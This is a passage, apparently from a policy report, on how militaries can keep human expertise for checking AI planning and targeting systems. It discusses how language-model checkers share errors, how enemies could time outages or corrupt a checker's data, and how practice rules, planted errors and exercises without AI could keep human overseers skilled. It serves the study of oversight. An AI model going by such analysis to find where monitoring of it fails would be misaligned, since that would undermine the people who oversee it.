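Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With a correlation of 0.3, which is typical of the models tested, about 2.5 percent of false claims would get past both systems. The pair would still do better than either system alone, but it would let through five times as many false claims as it would if the two systems' errors were independent.

Buying the two systems from different companies, the obvious remedy, helped little in Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 openly available models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. That rate either fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent or rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, depending on how the researchers read the models' judgements.

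Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given.

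Adding more models as checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the relationship between pairs of sentences. Their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, so a headquarters would be mistaken to treat unanimity as near certainty. The test counted as correct whichever answer most of 100 people chose, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

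*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4 percent of the questions in a test on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote of the models got only 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A lawyer who knew the subject might have recognized correct answers that the vote missed.

Also, if every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing between their answers can produce the right one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model failed on 17 of them (5.2 percent). That was more than twice the share predicted from the correlation between pairs of models. A military force that measured only how often two checkers err together could therefore underestimate how often all of its checkers fail at once.

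The eight security reviewers show the same pattern with newer models. Together they found 91.3 percent of the flaws, but all eight missed the other 23. If their errors had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. Yang and colleagues say that shared training data could be the cause, but that those flaws may simply be harder to find or their own grading too strict. The cause matters for the human reserve because, if the flaws were hard for everyone, human reviewers would probably have missed most of them too. Nobody tested human reviewers on the same changes.

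In 68 percent of the misses, the AI model pointed to a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. An expert who checked the file might still have found the real problem, while a reviewer who could only judge whether the explanation sounded right might have dismissed the warning.

Forecasting is the closest comparison to intelligence assessment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from three leading companies on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula Kohli uses, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may behave differently. But Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect greater accuracy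 alone to make models' errors more independent.

People can be worth keeping as checkers even when they are less accurate than the machine, because they make different mistakes. This is why the fact-checking experiment worked.

### A second source is better than a second model

Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second AI may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. At Minab, a second model that read the same outdated database entry would have had no basis for detecting the error, even if a different company had made the model. A simple program with access to a recent image might have caught it.

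A checker's independence depends more on where it gets its evidence than on who built it. For the tanker plan, a fixed rule about fuel fittings is a better second check than another language model, because the rule's result does not depend on whether the plan looks normal. For missile warning, ground radar data can contradict satellite data. Armed forces could do some of their checking this way and would then need fewer experts.

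Militaries would still need some human expertise. People have to write the rules for checking, notice when a new aircraft makes those rules obsolete, and decide which source is wrong when two disagree.

### An enemy can choose the moment

A civilian organisation can expect most of its outages to be random. Gan and Gan's model assumes that errors and outages occur independently of how much skill the staff have lost. An enemy would try to cause them when the staff were least able to cope, for instance by cutting a network or jamming a satellite link just before an attack.

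In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors on average, but it misses 78.5 percent at the start of an outage that follows a long period without one. An enemy would aim to attack at that moment. High average reliability gives little protection, because a checker that works 99 percent of the time can still be down for the first three days of a war.

A minimum standard is safer because it applies however rare an outage is. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring each organisation to keep enough human skill to catch at least half of the errors whenever its checker fails. The two organisations with weaker checkers already have enough skill, so the requirement adds nothing to their costs. It raises costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker. This figure depends on the same invented parameters, but it suggests that a modest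 standard need not cancel out the savings from automation.

The standard would not stop every attack. An enemy can cause errors that nobody trained for, or more errors than reviewers can check. A decoy that fools one image-recognition model may fool others if they share errors, as language models do.

Partial failures may be more dangerous than total ones. If the planning software and its checker run on the same network, an outage stops both, and the staff at least know they have to plan by hand. If only the checker fails, or someone corrupts the data it relies on, the software can go on producing plans that look as good as ever.

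### Waiting, or accepting more false alarms

People do not have to make up for all of the lost checking. Gan and Gan note that a force may need little or no human reserve for a decision it can safely postpone until the checker works again or experts arrive from elsewhere. Postponing is often realistic for a planned strike on a fixed building, though commanders may be unwilling to wait at the start of a war.

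Other decisions cannot wait. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and a mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour. But people can add little in only seconds, so a human reserve is probably most useful for decisions that allow minutes or hours of thought but not days of delay. Much wartime targeting and planning is of this kind.

Reviewers can also catch more errors without extra training by objecting more readily. In the simulation, if the least skilled staff wrongly object to 20 percent of sound items instead of 5 percent, the share of errors they catch when the checker fails rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

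Stopping more bad files also holds up more sound ones. Suppose 1,000 target files include 100 bad ones. At the lower rate, the staff would stop about 21 bad files and hold up 45 sound ones. At the higher rate, they would stop about 51 and hold up 180. A commander might accept the extra delays for strikes near homes and schools. In missile defence, a false alarm of this sort means holding fire on a real missile, so the crew would have much less room to be cautious.

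Even allowing many false alarms cannot make up for a lack of skill when the standard is strict. To catch 99 percent of errors without the checker, people would need a skill of 15.5 at a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 9.8 at a 20 percent rate, compared with 2.46 in the middle organisation.

### How many people, and how good?

The d' values measure how well people check each item, but a force also needs enough people to check them all. At half an hour per file, checking the roughly 340 targets that US forces struck each day early in the war with Iran would take 170 hours, or about 14 people on 12-hour shifts. If an AI checker sent people only the 15 percent of files it was unsure about, the work would fall to about 25 hours, which two people could do.

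A command that staffed for an ordinary day would have two reviewers on the day it needed 14. It would probably still require them to approve every file. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of oversight, which makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The command could plan to borrow reviewers from other posts, as long as they had kept up the skill.

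A force could test how well its staff catch errors using Gan and Gan's proposed method. It would plant known errors in files that experts had already verified, then have staff review some files with the checker and some without it, counting false alarms as well as errors caught. It would also test the checker alone. If staff with the checker do worse than the sum of the separate scores predicts, either they are not using its evidence fully, perhaps because they defer to it, or its evidence duplicates what they already had.

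A force should run the planning software through the same test and count the errors that both the software and the checker accept. Where nobody knows the right answer, it could use a technique from Gorbett and colleagues, who asked models about pairs of opposite claims. If two models both accept that a building is in military use and also that it is not, they share an error, whichever claim is true. This technique misses shared errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

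With 100 files containing planted errors and 100 sound files, a force could distinguish staff who catch half of the errors from staff who catch 90 percent. It would need many more files or repeated tests to detect the skill lost over a single period. The test would also show only how well staff catch the kinds of error its designers thought to include.

The checker also needs regular tests on current work, because it can get worse without anyone noticing, for example when an enemy changes its equipment. The people on shift see one file at a time and may miss a gradual decline, so Gaube and colleagues suggest assigning others to monitor a system's performance across many cases.

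These tests would also show whether Gan and Gan are right that better checkers weaken people's own skills. A force could introduce a checker to its headquarters one at a time, in random order, and compare the unaided scores of staff who had used it for a year with those of staff who had not yet received it. It could also give extra practice to a random selection of the headquarters that had the checker, to see whether this prevented any decline.

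## What keeps expertise alive, and what does it cost?

Practice takes people away from other work, so an armed force has to choose which skills are worth the time. Aviation and nuclear power already have rules that require a minimum amount of practice, but people can satisfy some of them without using the skill most at risk. Planted errors, longer postings for specialists and exercises without AI also look promising, though there is little published evidence on how well they preserve the ability to check a machine. The best-known rules on military AI cover training but don't require anyone to prove they can find errors without the software.

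### Which skills deserve keeping?

In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) proposes that the US Army draw a "competence line" through its work. Machines would take over some tasks, people and machines would share others, and soldiers would have to remain able to do the rest without help. Commanders would draw the line for their own units, then train and assess soldiers against it.

Reid wants soldiers to be able to fight when AI systems are "wrong, unavailable, or insufficient". A planner has to build a plan if the software is unavailable, but only has to find the mistake if it is wrong. An army could therefore give a task to machines and still need people who can check the work, so it should decide separately which tasks people must be able to do and which they must be able to check. Leaving these decisions to commanders is also risky, because they usually leave their posts before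 they see the benefit of training.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a limited supply that runs down with fatigue and stress. They argue that, by default, people should not use a system whose workings they can't see. People should hand over a task only if they would otherwise run out of judgement before making all their important decisions. Wood and Rebera illustrate this with an imaginary meter that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who delegated work and ended the day with plenty left on the meter had delegated too much.

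People who followed this rule would keep doing much of the work themselves, and so keep many of their skills. But Wood and Rebera acknowledge a harder case, in which people always hand over the same narrow task first because doing so saves the most effort. They see "no clear and surefire method" of preventing the loss of that skill. They suggest that self-reflection may help, and that people might in effect exchange some technical skill for better judgement.

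The exchange is less attractive than it sounds, because judgement seems to depend on technical experience. In Wood and Rebera's own account, a veteran commander decides quickly and with little effort, using intuitions built up over years, while a novice uses up much more judgement on the same decision. An essay from the Modern War Institute similarly argues that leaders must master the science of warfighting before they can practise its art. Analysts also can't avoid Maven by default if their headquarters has adopted it for everyone.

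Checking a target's location by hand is a good test of both proposals. The reviewer finds the building in a recent image, matches it to a map by its roads and other landmarks, reads off the coordinates and compares them with those in the file. One second of latitude is about 31 metres on the ground, so typing 21 seconds instead of 12 moves the point by about 280 metres. For this job, the competence line might look like this:

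| Step | Who should be able to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convert coordinates between formats | Machine | A second program can repeat the arithmetic |
| Measure the building's exact position | Person and machine together | Software is more precise, but a person with a map can catch a large slip |
| Match the building in the image to the one in the file | Person without AI | It gives the reviewer evidence that has not come through the software |
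| Recognise what the building is used for now | Person without AI | The coordinates can be right and the label out of date |

A reviewer with good judgement but no practice with maps might feel uneasy about a file and ask for more time, but would not find the swapped digits. An army can let its reviewers forget how to convert coordinates, because another program can do it. They still need to know how to match images to files, because without that evidence they have little to judge.

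The Minab strike suggests that the last check in the table most deserves the training time. A reviewer who plotted the coordinates perfectly would apparently still have put the point on the school. Teaching every officer to plot coordinates would not have helped if nobody had time to look at new images.

### Practice floors

A practice floor is a rule that people must do a task by hand a minimum number of times to stay qualified. The closest existing rules count hours or repetitions. *Conditions of licenses*, in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning. Gan and Gan add that every operator takes a test and practises specified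 emergencies each year.

Airline pilots have a lighter requirement. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, they need three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 90 days, which they can do in a simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure. FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls these simulator sessions a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

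Neither rule specifies how much of the work people must do without automation. Three landings also seem too few to preserve precision, since the less accurate long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* were making six to nine landings in 90 days.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encouraged airlines in January 2013 to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots did so. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flight time, but it had not checked whether its advice had changed anything. The auditors cited a 2010 study in which pilots' average scores on various manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard.

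The auditors also examined monitoring, which is the part of a pilot's job most like an officer's review of a plan. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it except by observing what pilots called out during a flight.

The FAA's later *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives further guidance and recommended practices on manual flight, and AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reported that the draft encouraged more hand flying on regular flights. But these recommendations don't set a minimum or show how much hand flying pilots actually do. A headquarters could more easily find out how often its analysts work without software recommendations if the software recorded when they did so.

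How much time a minimum practice requirement takes depends on the task. If a targeting cell of 20 analysts adopted the reactor operators' minimum of 56 hours a quarter and did all of it by hand, the practice would take 1,120 hours a quarter, or about two people's full-time work. It would add less work if the analysts practised on files that the cell had to check anyway. Nobody has shown that 56 hours is the right amount for analysts. For planners, the requirement might take very little time. At the Nellis pace of 19 minutes per plan, a planner who built one by hand each week would spend about four hours a quarter on it, though real plans often take longer.

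Gan and Gan warn that counting course hours does not show that anyone has learned. Any minimum requirement therefore needs a test as well, or people will meet it without much thought.

### Exercises without AI

A headquarters can also switch off its AI for a day and see how the staff cope. Unlike individual practice, this tests whether a team can still share information and reach decisions. The evidence that it preserves skill is indirect and comes mainly from Tatel's finding on the benefit of occasional practice.

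Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* that the Army is renewing its emphasis on basic soldiering skills, such as navigating by map and compass, because troops may not have GPS or radio on future battlefields.

The loss of AI is harder to rehearse. A soldier with a map can usually still reach the right hill, only more slowly, but analysts without software can't review thousands of images in time to be useful. The exercise should make them choose the few targets to focus on. They will also need the original images and some older tools, which may no longer be available. Holding the exercise one day a quarter would take less than 2 percent of working time. Some exercises should rehearse a partial failure by switching off only the checker.

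The US Navy's experience with celestial navigation shows that a force can restore a skill it has dropped. A navigator measures the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant, then uses the time and tables to work out the ship's position. GPS gives a far more accurate position in seconds, and in the late 1990s the Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its required teaching. The Navy later grew worried that an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation, so it restored the training for ships' navigators and then, in 2015, for the Academy's midshipmen.

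Celestial navigation was relatively easy to recover because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and international rules still required merchant officers to learn it. The old textbooks were also still correct, whereas knowledge of an opponent's air defences goes out of date. The Naval Academy's first new lessons took only a few hours, which is enough to explain the method but not to make anyone good with a sextant on a moving ship.

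### Planted errors

A 2005 experiment published in *Nature* supports Bainbridge's view that people are bad at watching for rare errors. Volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this problem with X-ray machines that insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and then tell screeners whether they noticed.

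A headquarters could do the same by planting flawed plans and target files among the real ones. This would measure analysts' skill, as in Gan and Gan's proposed test, and also give them feedback they rarely get. If staff already reviewed 340 files a day, ten planted files would make up about 3 percent of the total, close to the share of bad plans from the best tool at Nellis. At half an hour per file, reviewing them would add five hours of work a day, plus the time experts spend creating them.

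Planting errors to test staff is much more dangerous in targeting than in airport screening, because an officer who misses a fake target could send a missile to a real place, while a screener who misses a fake gun only lets an ordinary bag through. A separate training system would be safer, but staff would know it was a drill and might look harder than usual. The errors should be based on real mistakes, such as an outdated image or a tanker with the wrong fuel fitting, so that staff don't just learn to recognise artificial ones.

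### Career tracks for analysts

Longer postings would address Hawley's complaint that Patriot soldiers leave hands-on jobs too soon. An armed force could create a separate career track that promotes analysts for deepening their knowledge of one subject.

*Army Creating New Artificial Intelligence-Focused Occupational Specialty and Officer Field* (2025) describes the US Army's plan for a specialty and an officer field that would let soldiers build a full career in AI. These specialists will be useful for running the software, but the Army will still need people who can interpret the images themselves, for example by recognizing a missile launcher under a tarpaulin.

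Maintaining expertise takes less training if only a few people need it. According to MilitarySpot's *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force*, each division of the Army's doctrine writers has one AI expert and everyone else learns the basics, just as all soldiers learn lifesaving skills but each platoon has a medic. A targeting staff could do the reverse, with everyone using AI and a few people staying highly skilled at working without it.

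One such person per section would not be enough. Covering a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people on 40-hour weeks can work, even before leave and illness. A force would lose some flexibility, because an officer who spends ten years on one country's air defences does not learn to run a logistics section. It would also have to create senior posts for these specialists, or many would leave for better-paid work.

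### What military schools could change

Schools have the most influence over whether recruits learn the skill at all. In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia borrow the term "mis-skilling" from medicine for cases where AI reinforces incorrect behaviour. Mis-skilling differs from losing a skill or never learning one. A student who learns tanker planning from software with a faulty rule will repeat the error and believe it is correct, and in an exam that relied on the same software, the wrong answer would be marked correct.

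Augier and Porchia want schools to use AI in class in ways that keep students mentally engaged. One way may be to have the AI give hints instead of answers, as the chatbot for Turkish pupils did. A staff college could also have students write a plan without AI, compare it with an AI's plan and defend the differences.

Written work may no longer be a reliable way to assess students. *From the Editor in Chief* (2026), in the US Army War College's journal, introduces a study in which three faculty panels tested whether AI could pass the college. Oral exams are harder to hand over to a chatbot, but they would take more of instructors' time. At half an hour per student, examining a class of 15 would take an instructor about a day.

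Analysts also need to learn about the tools. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues that they should be able to question AI output without needing to know how to build the software. It distinguishes tasks that AI only speeds up from those that people could not practically do themselves. For the first kind, a school can compare a student's unaided answer with the machine's. For the second, the student has to ask what data the tool was trained on and what else could explain the result. The essay adds that analysts will still need their traditional training for unprecedented events, for which AI may have too little relevant data to learn from.

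### A smaller headquarters as an experiment

Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to test a smaller, more expert staff at one headquarters. They think such a staff could disperse more easily and emit fewer signals for an enemy to detect. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* also favours smaller staffs, partly because Chinese attacks could disrupt large, centralised ones.

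Richards and Arrington recognise that removing too many people creates "single points of failure". Suppose each expert is available 80 percent of the time and their absences are independent. A section with four experts would have none available about 0.2 percent of the time, but with two the figure would be 4 percent, and with one it would be 20 percent. If all four worked in the same room, however, one missile could kill or injure them all, so spreading people out may sometimes protect a headquarters better than adding more.

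The trial would have to measure more than speed to show whether a smaller staff can oversee its software. The staff might do well for months using skills they learned in larger headquarters, as the first operators did in the automated plants Bainbridge described. The Pentagon could give the small headquarters and an ordinary one the same planted errors, then cut their networks and remove a section chief from each. It would also need to continue the trial until people trained only in the smaller staff had replaced some of the original experts. That could take years, but shorter tests could reveal whether the staff was too small to cope with losses.

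### Does any rule require proof of unaided skill?

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training that helps them understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. That training mostly covers knowledge of the tool, and the directive does not require operators to show that they can detect the system's errors by other means. It also generally does not cover software that only recommends targets or drafts plans for people to approve.

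The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a framework for assessing AI models. Neither provision requires testing the people who will check the models' work.

Gan and Gan explain that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and that organisations using those systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not specify how overseers keep that competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could manage without it. It also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A purely military targeting system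 would therefore be exempt, although a system that an army shared with the police could fall under the Act when the police used it.

The rules for US reactor operators come closest to requiring proof of continued skill, since they combine time on shift with an annual test. None of the military or EU provisions described here has a comparable requirement for checking automated systems unaided. Individual services may have stricter rules for particular jobs. Israeli Patriot operators, for example, had to pass a periodic exam to stay on alert duty.

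A similar rule for targeting could bar people from approving target files unless, in the past 90 days, they had reviewed a test set without AI and found a required share of the errors without raising too many false alarms. The difficulty would be having enough qualified people. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called human oversight "untenable" after staff cuts. A military command short of qualified reviewers would have to slow its work, borrow reviewers or waive the rule. Commanders would be most tempted to waive it at the start of a war, so someone outside the command should hold that authority.
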